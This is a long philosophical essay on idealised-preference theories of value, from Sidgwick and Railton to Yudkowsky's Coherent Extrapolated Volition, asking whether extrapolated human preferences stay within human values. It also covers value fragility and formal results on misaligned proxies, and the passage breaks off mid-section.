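# Do idealised human preferences stay within human values, or can they end up anywhere?

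## What is an idealised-preference procedure, and what is in dispute?

Some theories of value, and some proposals for what a very powerful AI should aim at, appeal to what people would want if they knew more, thought longer and were more as they wish to be. Their rationale is that what people want now often rests on ignorance or haste. Philosophers and AI theorists disagree about whether the improved wants would still be recognisably human or could be almost anything.

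A man wants a gin and tonic and believes the glass in front of him contains gin, but it contains petrol. If he knew this, he would not want that glass. Bernard Williams discusses nearly the same case in *Internal and external reasons* and finds it very odd to say that the man has a reason to drink the petrol, even though the man thinks he has one. The man has chosen a bad means to something he wants, and learning one fact would correct his choice without calling his liking for gin into question.

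*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), an essay about what to ask of a superintelligent AI, starts from a similar mistake. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B, so giving him box A wouldn't help him. Yudkowsky then considers a much harder case, in which Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, and the question is what he would want the code of a benevolent AI to look like. Fred would need to learn whole disciplines rather than a single fact, answer moral questions he doesn't yet know how to ask, and perhaps become smarter. That would take years, and Yudkowsky grants that different possible futures of Fred would probably write different AIs. He also wonders whether today's Fred would recognise any of these people.

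The petrol case is easy because the man's belief changes but his wish for gin does not, so anyone can check the correction against that wish. Fred's education may change what he wants for its own sake, including the wishes that would have served as the check. There is no sharp line between the two cases. Williams points out that ordinary deliberation already does more than find means to fixed ends. Someone who wants an entertaining evening has to work out what would count as one, and someone who vividly imagines getting what he wants may lose the desire for it or acquire a new one. Fred's present wishes also still provide some check. As Yudkowsky says, Fred may not know what a paperclip or a solar system is, but he would still not want an AI to turn the solar system into paperclips.

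### The parts of a procedure

An idealised-preference procedure is a rule for changing a person's or group's present attitudes in ways that count as improvements and identifying what the person or group would then want. Extrapolation means carrying out such a procedure, either by actually changing the attitudes or by calculating the outcome of doing so. The result is the set of preferences this produces or, by extension, the world those preferences would favour.

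Every procedure starts from a person or group with their present attitudes. This starting point is one thirsty man in the petrol case and everyone alive in Yudkowsky's proposal.

The procedure also needs a list of permitted changes. Yudkowsky remarks that he could call a process "volition-extrapolating" even if it replaced Fred with a potted plant and decoded the waving of the leaves, but the label would not make it true. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, an article from a wiki on AI alignment, permits more knowledge, more consideration of arguments, and more self-knowledge with some added self-control. It also separates valid arguments from other things that change minds, which might include spinning spiral patterns that in effect hack the brain. The list therefore has to contain a standard for what counts as an improvement, and people can disagree about that standard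 too.

The procedure also has a stopping rule, which sets how far to extrapolate. For the gin drinker, extrapolation can stop once he knows what is in the glass. Fred's case has no such natural end, and further extrapolation may keep producing different answers. Yudkowsky imagines an 80% probability that our unimaginably distant future selves would attach a huge value to cheesecake for no reason we can follow. He thinks this is a poor reason to fill present lives with cheesecake but a decent reason to stop people destroying the cheesecakes that exist. He therefore lets our distant future selves forbid things more readily than command them.

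A procedure for a group also needs aggregation, a way of combining several people's preferences into one ranking or decision.

### From Sidgwick to Railton

The idea is much older than AI. In *Methods of Ethics*, a Victorian treatise on moral philosophy, Sidgwick began with the suggestion that a man's good is whatever he desires. He rejected it because people desire champagne that is sure to disagree with them, and revenge when their real interest lies in making peace. Even when they foresee the consequences, he noted, they don't feel them in advance. Nor does a lack of regret show that a person has chosen well. Sidgwick saw that some conduct changes what a man is able to desire, so he may live until death as a contented pig when he could have been something better. Sidgwick therefore defined a man's good as what he would desire *now* if he accurately foresaw the consequences of every course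 open to him and fully realised them in imagination. "Now" matters because it means the man judges each course before it can change his desires. Sidgwick called this definition admissible, but thought it closer to common sense to bring in what one would desire if one's desires were in harmony with reason.

Roderick Firth's 1952 version concerned moral rightness and did not start from any particular individual. It appealed to the reactions of an ideal observer who knows and can vividly imagine all the non-moral facts, has no personal stake and no particular passions, is consistent, and is otherwise normal. Most of what makes this observer human is in the last condition. Kawall explains that, on theories of this type, acts are right because the observer would favour them, and the observer does not merely detect which acts are right.

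In 1979, Richard Brandt proposed that a desire is rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person repeatedly and vividly confronts the desire with relevant information. He described this process as "maximal criticism and correction by facts and logic" (quoted in Loeb 1995). No therapist supplies any values, so a desire survives because the person still has it after being exposed to the facts.

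The most careful statement of the individual version is probably in Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986). Suppose an actual person, A, had full information about himself and his circumstances, unlimited powers of thought and imagination, and flawless reasoning about means. Railton calls this improved person A+. We then ask A+ what he would want himself to want if he were back in A's position, rather than what he wants for himself now, because the two are in different situations. A+ has no use for more information, since he already has all of it, while A may need it badly.

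Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and homesick and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated without knowing it, and milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, a version of Lonnie who knows this, would want Lonnie to want clear fluids, so on Railton's account clear fluids are good for Lonnie. Railton holds that the facts about Lonnie's body and circumstances make clear fluids good for him, and that Lonnie-Plus is responding to those facts.

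Murphy (1999) compares these accounts and finds that they idealise differently. Sidgwick and Railton require full information, while Brandt requires only information about established facts, and only Railton considers desires about desires. Velleman (1988) had serious qualms about Brandt's definition, which he compared with similar ones in Sidgwick, John Rawls and Railton. More recently, Zhuang (2025) argues that Railton's full-information analysis of non-moral value can hardly achieve all of its aims.

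### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky's 2004 essay turned a theory about what is good into a proposal for building an AI. Under coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, the AI would act on what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, where those wishes agree. Yudkowsky calls his own definition poetic and explains it phrase by phrase.

- "Knew more" covers Fred and the boxes.
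- "Thought faster" includes thinking better. Someone with an elaborate scheme of ropes and sticks for reaching a banana would, after another week's thought, see a simple way to do it and prefer that.
- "Were more the people we wished we were" is the clause that reaches ends. Fred has decided to kill Steve, and says it is because Steve hurts people. A look inside Fred's mind shows that he simply hates Steve. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and hopes one day to be free of it. With the hatred reduced, he would be horrified at his earlier plan, so Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of what Fred's volition contains.
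- "Had grown up farther together" rules out extrapolating the person you would become alone in a padded cell. Some of what makes people nicer comes from other people.
- "Where the extrapolation converges rather than diverges" tells the AI to leave options open wherever humanity's course depends on decisions it has not yet made.
- "Where our wishes cohere rather than interfere" concerns agreement between people, which is not a head count. A strong, clear preference in 10% of humanity might offset a slight and muddled one in 60%.
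- "Extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated" means asking Fred whether he wants a given desire included before asking what follows from it.
- "Interpreted as we wish that interpreted" allows the procedure to rewrite itself, or to replace itself with something else altogether.

The first four phrases describe permitted changes. The two about convergence and coherence limit what the AI may do with the answers, and they can leave it with nothing to do, because Yudkowsky accepts "humanity does not want anything coherent" as a possible finding. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement, predicts partial agreement, in which nearly everyone might still want not to be turned into paperclips but people would never agree on pizza toppings. On its account, the AI should then prevent people from being turned into paperclips and not interfere with pizza toppings.

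The last two phrases give control of the procedure to the people it applies to, but not from the first step. Yudkowsky says that people cannot ask what definition of wisdom they would choose if they were wiser without already having some definition of "wiser", so the programmers must supply a first version. He meant CEV itself to be only that first version, a way of finding out what humanity would like instead. Arbital adds that nobody should attempt CEV with the first very advanced AI they build.

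### The two claims

The range claim is that idealising human preferences gives a result within the range of human values, because the procedure starts from human preferences and improves them by human standards. The arbitrariness claim is that the human starting point constrains the result so little that it could be almost anything, and that most of the possible results are bad.

The range claim and the arbitrariness claim are not exact opposites. Someone could reject the range claim and expect the result to be better than anything humans have valued so far. The arbitrariness claim has two halves that need separate arguments, since a procedure might be very loosely tied to its starting point and still tend to produce good results.

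Both claims find some support in Yudkowsky's essay. He writes that extrapolation "seeks out the light in human nature", meaning things like love, fairness, compassion and fun, but then adds, "I think. I'm not sure about this part." He concedes to an uneasy correspondent that CEV could in theory do "arbitrarily awful things" if the extrapolation did not find that light. As a safeguard, he proposes a Last Judge, a person who would look at the predicted outcome before anything irrevocable happened and answer only yes or no. He would have less need for this safeguard if he were sure of the range claim.

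Much of the disagreement depends on what "within human values" means. It could mean values that some person now holds. That range is broad and includes cruelty, though it presumably excludes placing enormous value on cheesecake.

"Human values" could also mean values that a human being could come to hold. The range claim then depends on which ways of coming to hold a value count. Years of study surely count. If the spinning spirals count too, the claim is close to trivial, because a human could come to hold nearly any value by some route. Even on this generous reading, the claim might fail. Yudkowsky warns that an extrapolation carried far enough may end in something too powerful and alien for the present person to comprehend, and it is doubtful whether a human could hold the wishes of such a being.

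The phrase could also mean values that present humans would approve of, in which case it matters when they are asked. Yudkowsky uses a rough measure of this called "distance". At short distance, you would readily agree with your extrapolated wish once someone explained it. At medium distance, it would seem obvious only after long education and argument. At long distance, you would find it incomprehensible. Anyone who says people "would approve" of a result should say at which distance.

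The result of idealisation can be thoroughly human and still bad. Yudkowsky considers the possibility that only 20% of people care about fairness when extrapolated, and that the other 80% pass a rule letting anyone with computing power do as they like with it, including creating innocent minds and torturing them. The majority loses nothing under this rule, so ordinary selfishness and indifference are enough to produce it, without any alien values. Railton similarly allows that some individuals might be so constituted that "not-very-appetizing things" are essential to their flourishing, and he thought it wishful to define that possibility away.

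A result can also be unfamiliar and good. Yudkowsky asks how Americans of 1800 would have reacted to the America of 2000. Many would have been horrified that federal law had settled the question of slavery for every state. Even most abolitionists, he thinks, would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and some might have wondered whether abolition was a good idea if it led to this. Most people today count both changes as gains. He expects that any good future would likewise contain something that would horrify us.

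Whether a result is human and whether it is good are separate questions, and the second needs a standard. For now, "bad" means bad in the judgement of most people alive today. This gives the word a definite meaning, but the standard is rough, since in 1800 it would have condemned interracial marriage. If "within human values" means what people now would approve of at first sight, then a result outside human values is more or less bad by definition, and the range claim would be very reassuring if it were true. But the procedure's human origin doesn't establish the claim on that reading. It most directly supports the reading on which "within human values" means values a human could come to hold, and the majority's rule about torture easily passes that test.

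## Why might the result stay within human values?

Three arguments support the range claim. The first appeals to the material a procedure works on, the second to the person's endorsement of each change, and the third to a psychology that all humans share. Yudkowsky supplies most of the ideas behind all three, though he never sets them out as premises and conclusions.

### The argument from material

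Suppose an idealised-preference procedure starts with a person's attitudes and adds only facts and reasoning. If facts and reasoning contain no aims, every aim in the result must come from that person. The petrol case clearly works this way.

People who worry about CEV tend to imagine some horrible output and say "Yuck". Yudkowsky replies that CEV extrapolates from the part of them that says "Yuck", not the part that imagined the output. Anyone who calls humanity rotten must be comparing it with something nicer, which a human brain also imagined.

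He also compares extrapolation with giving an AI a list of rules. If human psychology has 245 drives and the programmers roughly copy ten of them into the AI, it will ignore the other 235 and might keep everyone safe by taking away their liberty. An extrapolation starts from all 245, including those nobody would have thought to write down.

Learning facts can change what people want, even if the facts themselves contain no aims. Someone who reads a book about octopuses may come to care about them for their own sake, although none of her earlier wishes called for it. A defender of the argument will say that the book gave a new object to sympathy and curiosity she already had, which is probably right. But then the argument shows only that the new desire came from some human disposition combined with some facts. Idealised people who ended up far from our values, with a passion for cheesecake,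 could presumably trace it to a human sweet tooth in the same way.

In other cases, a person keeps an aim after the false belief behind it is corrected. Fred, the hunter-gatherer, hopes to become a celestial being of pure energy who hates nobody. Yudkowsky supposes that Fred's wish to be rid of hatred grows stronger over the years, even after he learns that celestial beings are a myth. But this is only an assumption about Fred. Another man might have lost interest in giving up hatred when he stopped believing the myth, and we can't use the argument from material to predict which way a given person would respond.

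CEV also does more than add facts and reasoning. Yudkowsky lets "thought faster" cover extra computing power and extra neurons, and "more the people we wished we were" weakens Fred's hatred. These changes alter the proportions of what is already in a person's mind, which can matter a great deal. If an AI that lacks most human drives is dangerous, a procedure that strengthens some drives and weakens others deserves some suspicion too. Yudkowsky defends weakening the hatred on different grounds, arguing that Fred himself would want it.

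### The argument from endorsement

If a person's own standards approve each change, and changes approved this way never take people outside their own values, then the result stays within their values, however many changes there are.

When a correspondent suggested that an AI should follow the vision of the wisest few, Yudkowsky asked how it would identify them except by people's own judgement of wisdom. The AI could work out what definition of wisdom you would choose if you knew more and thought faster, then what definition that wiser version of you would choose, and so on until the answer stopped changing. He replies similarly to anyone who wants to extrapolate compassion and leave out hatred. They have already judged that compassion is better, and CEV extrapolates that judgement too. He uses "humane" to mean what people, being human, wish they were, as distinct from what they are.

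Approval does not necessarily pass along a chain. You may trust your doctor's judgement, and she may trust her stockbroker's, without your having any reason to trust the stockbroker. If P0 is the present person and P1 to P20 are successively improved versions, the premises imply that each version approves of becoming the next, but not that P0 would approve of P20. Each approval comes from a different judge, and the earlier changes shaped the later judges' standards. We need examples to judge how often such a series drifts, but the argument needs something more to rule drift out.

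P0 could approve the whole series in advance. People do something like this when they sign up for an education they know will change their tastes. But P0 would be approving a process without seeing where it leads, and might withdraw that approval on seeing P20. Yudkowsky seems to recognise this problem. He can imagine handing the world to a volition he finds incomprehensible, but he would want a comprehensible reason to do it, because otherwise he finds it hard to remember why he cares.

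A better fix is to judge the extrapolation against P0 throughout and to trust it less the further it moves from P0. CEV includes a version of this idea.

### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky proposes three measures of how far to trust an extrapolated wish, and admits that they are ad hoc.

- **Spread** is unpredictability. If you have a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on things that nobody can calculate, then your extrapolated wish about bananas has spread.
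- **Muddle** is self-contradiction. If you got the banana you would not want it, and if you didn't get it you would complain.
- **Distance**, as before, is how hard the wish would be to explain to you now, but it also depends on how firm the steps were that led to it.

Idealisation can make your wishes more predictable while moving them a long way from anything you would recognise. For example, you may be torn between living in Detroit and living in Salt Lake City, whereas a nicer version of you would predictably move to Australia.

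Under CEV, an AI acts only when people's extrapolated wishes are coherent enough, which depends on spread and muddle as well as on how many people agree. Spread, muddle and disagreement all weaken commands faster than prohibitions, and steering the world towards one specific outcome takes far more coherence than ruling one out.

The AI leaves a particular matter open where wishes disagree about it. If the whole extrapolation is too chaotic, a young AI should leave the problem pending, call a programmer, or shut itself down in a controlled way, rather than guess.

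In an example from Arbital, a man prefers onions to pineapple on his pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. No consistent ranking fits these preferences, but an AI can still help him by letting him choose his own toppings and making sure the pizza isn't poisonous. If an algorithm found that humans have no coherent wishes, not even to avoid being eaten by a paperclip-making AI, then according to Arbital the programmers should suspect the algorithm and rethink it.

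Arbital points out a risk in that advice. If the programmers tried a dozen definitions (Yudkowsky would allow about three), the one that finally passed would probably be the first whose remaining flaws were hidden. For the same reason, if designers keep revising a procedure until its output looks human, that resemblance is no longer much evidence for the range claim.

The safeguards limit the damage if extrapolated wishes leave the human range, but they are no reason to think the wishes will stay inside it. Two days after drafting the essay, Yudkowsky also decided that the rules about coherence and influence might not belong in the first version of CEV, because they could make the programmers' initial choices too hard to overturn. Anyone who relies on those rules is therefore defending a more cautious proposal than the one Yudkowsky ended up with.

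### The argument from shared nature

The remaining argument starts from a biological point in Yudkowsky (2008), *The Psychological Unity of Humankind*. A complex adaptation needs many genes working together, but these have to evolve one at a time. A gene that helps only in the presence of another gene brings little advantage until the other gene is common. If an adaptation needs six genes and each occurs in 10% of the population, only one individual in a million will have all six. So by the time an adaptation has become complex, nearly every member of a sexually reproducing species has it, as all birds have wings, though details such as the smoothness of their feathers can vary.

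He thinks the same holds for the brain, except where selection pulled the two sexes in opposite directions. As evidence he cites Donald Brown's list of human universals, things so common that anthropologists hardly bother to report them, such as telling stories, making promises and being sexually jealous.

Yudkowsky's *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement* (2008) connects this with ethical disagreements, such as when Bob says that abortion is wrong and Sally says that it isn't. The philosopher Richard Chappell had objected that if Bob just means "forbidden by Bob's norms" when he says "wrong", then Sally isn't contradicting him. Yudkowsky answers that Bob can be mistaken about what his own norms forbid. Bob may have false beliefs about what a fetus can sense, he may have settled on a definition of a person while confused about consciousness, or his religious upbringing may still be biasing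 his judgement although he no longer regards it as a good guide. Sally thinks that most humans would agree with her if they had her facts and arguments, and Bob thinks the same about his view. On this account, they are trying to answer the same question, and at least one of them is wrong.

The argument is that humans share the same complex brain machinery, so with full information and enough thought they would reach roughly the same answers, and idealisation would remove most disagreement. In a 2004 essay, Yudkowsky adds that hatreds tend to cancel out, as when Israelis and Palestinians wish each other ill, while the wishes of people who love everyone add up. This seems too hopeful, because the wishes of two groups that hate the same third group also add up.

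The weak premise is that everyone would reach roughly the same answers. Nearly everyone may be capable of pity, loyalty and disgust, yet people may differ permanently in how much they feel and towards whom. These differences may be like those between languages. Nearly every child is born able to learn a language, but some grow up speaking Finnish and others Tamil, and neither group is making a mistake.

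Commenters on *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* raised several doubts. One disputed the genetics, noting that a gene can still spread when the gene it depends on is present in only 20% of the population, though selection for it is weaker. Another observed that what all humans share cannot settle a dispute between two of them, since nobody could hold a moral view that was really contrary to human nature. Replying to a third, a commenter who is apparently Yudkowsky granted that the principle does not hold for ideas, which people can change in many coordinated ways at once. This matters here because idealisation changes people largely through ideas.

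In the comments on *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement*, someone who avoids steak asked whether facts about cattle brains could bring them and steak eaters to agree. Another commenter replied that they accepted the facts and still thought eating steak was a good idea. One exchange proves very little, and more thought might have changed either person's mind. Yudkowsky allows that two people may wrongly believe they are asking the same moral question, but he considers this an extreme thing to say about a fellow human and recommends against it. That is sensible advice for arguing with people, but it isn't evidence that their disagreement rests on error.

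Smyth (2019), in *Moral disagreement and non-moral ignorance*, argues that ignorance of ordinary facts almost never explains the deepest moral differences. He is arguing against moral realism, the view that moral truths hold whatever anyone thinks of them, but the point applies here too. He recalls the crowd at an eighteenth-century execution by torture, who could see what was happening to the man. It is hard to name a missing fact that would have changed their minds.

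But Smyth also holds that disagreement among real people is no evidence about whether ideal reasoners would disagree, because we cannot know what they would believe. If he is right, history does not refute the argument from shared nature, and Brown's list gives it little support. His claim seems too strong for modest idealisations, where we can observe what real people do as they learn more.

### The denial of a shared core

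In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) reject the idea that people build their ethics on a shared human core. They follow the political philosopher Michael Walzer, who held that each culture has a "thick" morality full of local detail. People feel a breach of a local rule just as strongly as a breach of one that every culture has, and they can't easily tell the two kinds of rule apart. A morality that pleased everyone would have to be very thin, if it existed at all. Leibo and colleagues think societies hold together despite permanent disagreement because they have norms, courts and legislatures to manage conflict.

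Leibo and colleagues criticise coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). In their view, it suggests that all moral disagreement comes from misunderstanding, from too little thinking time or computing power, or from impulses that our best selves would reject. They point to a story in Yudkowsky's essay in which al-Qaeda programmers building a superintelligence wonder what advice they would give an atheist in their position. In their telling, the two sides discover that they agree on a single CEV.

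A defender can fairly say that this misreads the story. The two sides agree on a procedure, extrapolating everyone's preferences, but the programmers still expect it to end with all of humanity seeing the light of Islam. Yudkowsky says he doesn't know whether projects like these would have anything left to fight over. Arbital compares the two sides to scientists who disagree about the mass of an electron by a factor of a million but agree to settle it by experiment. It also concedes that humans probably do not all embody the same moral questions.

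The defender also argues that people can be wrong about their own norms, so how strongly they feel about a local rule now doesn't show whether they would still accept it after reflection.

Leibo and colleagues' other point is harder to answer. They deny that there is one correct way of reasoning that everybody accepts. Communities allow different kinds of argument, and an outsider who cannot assess an argument cannot tell whether it is a new form of logic or a new way of rationalising. If they are right, "adding only reasoning" means choosing whose reasoning to add. The two scientists don't have this problem, because both already accept experiments. Yudkowsky's programmers avoid it because he stipulates that they are exceptionally cautious and rational.

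The defender could let each person's own norms of argument govern that person's extrapolation. This repeats the argument from endorsement and has the same problem, since a person could approve of each step without approving of the whole series. It also makes different people more likely to end up with different values.

### What is left of the range claim

The range claim can be true even if people's idealised values differ. Bob and Sally could disagree for ever while both staying within human values, just as Finnish and Tamil are both human languages. A commenter in a 2012 forum thread, *[SEQ RERUN] Moral Error and Moral Disagreement*, suggests that reasonable people will probably differ in their personal ideals but are more likely to agree about justice, because people who want to keep discussing how to treat each other have to keep looking for rules they can all accept. This is plausible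 for people who need one another's cooperation.

Agreement is even easier to reach on outcomes that conflict with almost every human drive. A solar system made of paperclips would contain no food, friends, children or jokes, so Fred would still reject it even if most of his drives changed a good deal. By contrast, a rule that let people torture minds they had created would conflict mainly with fairness and compassion, so he might stop objecting if only two or three of his drives changed.

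The claim that idealised preferences stay within the range of human values therefore holds at least in a conditional form. It applies to a procedure that makes only changes the person's present standards approve, and that stops once the kinds of argument they already trust could no longer lead their present self to accept the result. The result will then be something a person could value, and it will very probably rule out the outcomes that nearly every human drive opposes.

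## Why might most possible results be bad?

If a procedure makes changes that people's present standards reject, or runs too long, its result may fall outside the range of human values without being bad. According to the arbitrariness claim, most possible results are also bad. The argument for this has four steps.

1. There are very many possible sets of values.
2. Few of them favour worlds that people now would call good.
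3. A procedure that does not reliably aim at those few will probably miss them.
4. If something powerful then optimises the world for values that miss, the loss becomes larger.

Optimising the world for some values means steering it towards whatever ranks highest by those values. If all four steps hold, and a procedure's result depends only weakly on its starting point, a powerful AI acting on that result will probably produce a bad outcome.

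The first step is hard to deny, since for any kind of object there is a possible set of values that consists only of wanting as many of them as possible. The second and fourth steps usually rest on value fragility, the thesis that a world strongly optimised for slightly wrong values would lose most of what matters. The third step is a claim about probability and needs separate support.

### A future that lacks only boredom

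The thesis comes from Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009). He imagines a mind that has almost all human values but doesn't mind repetition. It would work out the best possible experience and then replay it forever. Most people today would think this a terrible waste, but nothing is wrong by the standards the mind has kept, because the billionth replay is as good as the first.

Yudkowsky argues that most minds would explore only for as long as it was useful, and would then repeat the best option they had found. He considers wanting novelty for its own sake a quirk of human evolution. This is his reply to the objection that any intelligent mind would get bored, since a mind that never tries anything new gets stuck.

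Yudkowsky gives two more examples. A mind might value the feelings of discovery and love without caring whether they were about anything real, so it could feel that it had found the perfect lover when no such person existed. Another mind might make real discoveries but place no value on conscious experience, so no conscious being would enjoy them. Yudkowsky says he doesn't know whether this second kind of mind is possible.

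Yudkowsky claims that several omissions would be fatal, not that all would. In *In Praise of Boredom* he names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the qualities whose loss would be worst, though he calls making any such list a fool's errand. If an alien species had evolved just these few things, he says, we might want to be friends with it. If so, a good deal of human psychology could change without disaster, provided the essential parts remained.

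Yudkowsky concludes that the future will be nearly worthless without "detailed reliable inheritance from human morals and metamorals", where metamorals are the standards by which people revise their morals. He doesn't object to a future full of strange beings whose pursuits he could never understand, and expects something like that if things go well. But to change for the better we need a criterion of "better", and he thinks ours exists only in human brains.

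An idealised-preference procedure is meant to pass on exactly this inheritance, so value fragility is a reason to prefer one to a short list of aims that programmers write by hand. Fragility becomes an objection only if extrapolation can itself lose or distort something essential. This could plausibly happen to boredom. Many people wish they were less easily bored, and a woman with a tedious job might welcome every increase in patience she was offered, because that wish alone sets no limit on how patient she should become.

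### Two agents who nearly agree

According to a more general version of the thesis, if any two agents' values differ slightly after reflection, a future optimised very hard for one agent's values will be poor by the other's. In ordinary life, much the same things serve both agents, so the difference is hard to notice. Extreme optimisation searches a far larger set of options, including some that one agent ranks at the top and the other finds worthless.

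Theories of wellbeing show how this could happen. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025), an essay on how good the future could be, argues that the main theories now have similar practical implications. Whether wellbeing consists in pleasant experience, in getting what you want, or partly in goods such as knowledge and friendship, you can usually help people by giving them money, education or better health. A civilisation able to design new kinds of minds would have to choose between the theories. It could fill the world with blissful beings who had no knowledge and no friends. Two people who had always supported the same charities might then disagree about whether that future had any value.

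The thesis has exceptions. Someone who wants a single garden to exist will be happy in a world run by someone who wants gardens everywhere. Someone who cares only about preventing suffering may not object to a universe of paperclips. Fragility can also fail if one agent cares a little about what the other wants and the other's wants take few resources to satisfy. An extrapolated person would quite possibly care about present people in this way, although extrapolation could remove that concern too.

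This version of the thesis leaves open how often reflection leads similar people to different values. Two people might start with very different values and still converge, in which case fragility would not put them in conflict.

### What a small error can do

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) formalise the thesis in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. In their model, researchers train an AI until its values pass a test of how close they are to human values, then let it optimise the world. Any set of values that passes the test is called a "proxy".

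As the AI gains power, probability moves towards the states of the world that score highest on the proxy. One way to model this is to multiply each state's starting probability by e^(kg), where g is the state's proxy score and k is the AI's power, and rescale so that the probabilities add to one. When k is zero the probabilities don't change, and when k is very large the top-scoring state has nearly all the probability. A proxy is "catastrophic" if unlimited power drives expected human value down to the lowest level possible in that world, whatever the starting probabilities and method of optimisation.

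In the simplest case, the world has N possible states, each with a human score between 0 and 1, and the test limits the share of states on which the proxy's score may differ from the human one. Suppose humans give no state a 1 and don't give every state the same score. Cross and colleagues prove that a catastrophic proxy can then pass if and only if the test allows at least one wrong score. One such proxy gives the worst state a 1 and copies the human scores for all the others.

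One example is a railway junction with two trains and two switches. Humans give a score of 0.9 to sending both trains straight on, 0.7 or 0.4 to diverting just one, depending on which, and 0 to diverting both, which makes them crash. An AI that gives the crash a 1 will crash the trains, even if it agrees with humans on the other three scores.

Humans are safer if they regard some states as perfect, because a catastrophic proxy must then underrate every perfect state as well as overrate the worst one. If human scores take at least three different values and 100 of 1,000 states are perfect, the test would have to allow 101 errors for such a proxy to pass.

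The result is worse for a continuous world, where the human and proxy scores both vary continuously from state to state. The test requires that the two scores seldom differ by more than some tolerance. However strict the test is, some catastrophic proxy passes it. Such a proxy can follow the human scores almost everywhere and have a spike at the worst state that is narrow enough for it to still pass.

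Reflection is unlikely to give a person values like these, because she would have to change her mind about one terrible outcome but not about anything similar to it. Cross and colleagues also say that the spiked proxy is not particularly natural. They show that catastrophic proxies exist, but point out that this doesn't make them likely.

Their remaining model is closer to idealisation. Human value depends on a list of attributes, such as happiness or the number of cats, and more of any attribute is always better. The proxy also increases with each attribute but may trade them off differently. A combination of attributes is efficient if nobody could have more of one without less of another. Cross and colleagues prove that, if the world can contain only a limited amount of each attribute, some proxy of this kind will push human value down to a given level exactly when humans would rate at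 least one efficient combination that low.

They illustrate this with an AI that runs a restaurant and cares about both how many meals it serves and how satisfied its customers are. Depending on how it trades these off, it may serve as many meals as possible and give up satisfaction completely. CEV could make a similar change when it weakens one drive and leaves the others alone, as it does with Fred's hatred. The damage has a limit, because the AI will never accept less of one attribute when it could have more without reducing the others. This process can reach the very worst outcome only if the set of possible combinations has an odd shape.

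These theorems all concern an AI with unlimited power that pursues whatever it ranks highest. Cross and colleagues suggest considering other designs, such as quantilisers, which choose from a top fraction of the available actions instead of always taking the best one. The rules in CEV that make commands harder to issue than prohibitions might have a similar effect. An AI that mostly forbids things is not driving the world towards anyone's ideal, so slightly wrong values would do less harm. The fourth step of the argument therefore depends on both the result and what the AI is allowed to do with it.

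### How narrow is the target?

Moorhouse and MacAskill's main question, which bears on the second step, is how much of the range of possible futures is very good. They call a future "mostly great" if it has at least half the value of the best future that humanity could realistically reach, with extinction counting as zero. A future falls short if you should prefer a coin toss between that best future and extinction.

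Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live happily and do nearly anything they like without harming others, with no war and very little animal suffering. They list ways it could fall far short of the mostly great future many people would expect. Its people might own digital minds and treat them much worse than they should, or ban the most valuable experiences as unnatural. They might also lock in their values before thinking hard about them, or let those values drift until they are worthless.

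Past societies also had flaws like these. Moorhouse and MacAskill observe that they practised slavery and subjugated women, and that even the victims often didn't see that this was wrong. On many moral views the present is also a catastrophe, though for different reasons. A cosmopolitan points to the millions of children who die of preventable diseases, and an opponent of abortion points to the more than 70 million abortions a year.

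Moorhouse and MacAskill classify moral views as "fussy" or "easygoing". On a fussy view, a mostly great future is very unlikely (perhaps less than 1%) unless people make a serious effort to bring about the best outcomes. If value grows in proportion to the resources put to good use, even an ideal civilisation that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the possible value, because about 20 billion galaxies are within reach.

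One can avoid this by holding that value levels off as a civilisation grows. But if good and bad things level off separately, a tiny proportion of bad in a vast civilisation can cancel most of the good. An easygoing view therefore has to subtract the bad from the good first and let only the balance level off. On that view, if a million galaxies of misery exactly offset a million of happiness, adding one happy solar system would make the future mostly great. Moorhouse and MacAskill find this implausible and conclude that most plausible views are fussy.

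Even if they are right, this only weakly supports the second step, because a future far from the best possible can still be very good. The common-sense utopia may achieve a minute fraction of what is possible, yet almost anyone alive today would be delighted with it. A contributor to a *Better Futures* discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse likewise warns against thinking of such futures as barren or neutral. The argument works only if futures that are good by the standards of people now are rare, but Moorhouse and MacAskill mainly argue that nearly ideal futures are rare.

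### Ten components of value

Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that value may behave like a product of several factors, so that one very low factor pulls down the whole. They compare this to the way severe depression can pull down a life with good health, friends and money. If five independent factors are each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, each factor averages 0.5, but their product averages about 0.03.

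How much value survives extrapolation also depends on how the parts of value combine. Suppose value has ten equally important components, and each independently has a 90% chance of surviving. If value is the sum of the components, then on average 90% of it survives, and the chance of losing more than half is about 1 in 7,000. If value is their product, losing any one component destroys all of it. The chance that all ten survive is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so there is about a 65% chance that no value remains.

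Yudkowsky's view lies between these cases because he thinks only some losses are fatal. If three of the ten components are essential and the values of the other seven simply add up, there is about a 73% chance that all three essential components survive. In that case, the average loss among the other seven is only 10%.

Whether the ten components are independent matters as much as whether they are added or multiplied. If they are always kept or lost together, there is a 90% chance of keeping everything on either view. Human values are probably somewhere between fully independent and fully linked. Someone who lost all sympathy would probably also lose much of her interest in friendship and fairness, but her love of music might be unaffected.

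The number of components also depends partly on how we describe value. We might count friendship as one component with a 10% chance of being lost. If we instead count trust, affection and shared humour separately and give each an independent 10% chance, the chance of losing at least one rises to 27%, although friendship itself hasn't changed. Dividing value more finely while keeping the risk to each part the same therefore makes it look more fragile.

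### From "most possible" to "probable"

The third step has a similar problem. It assumes that if most possible values are bad, a procedure that isn't aimed at the good ones will probably produce bad ones. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), a sequel to *No Easy Eutopia*, calls a quick inference of this kind a mistake. Very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, but aircraft are common because engineers aim to build them. Evolution produced working wings without anyone aiming for them, even though very few genomes code for them.

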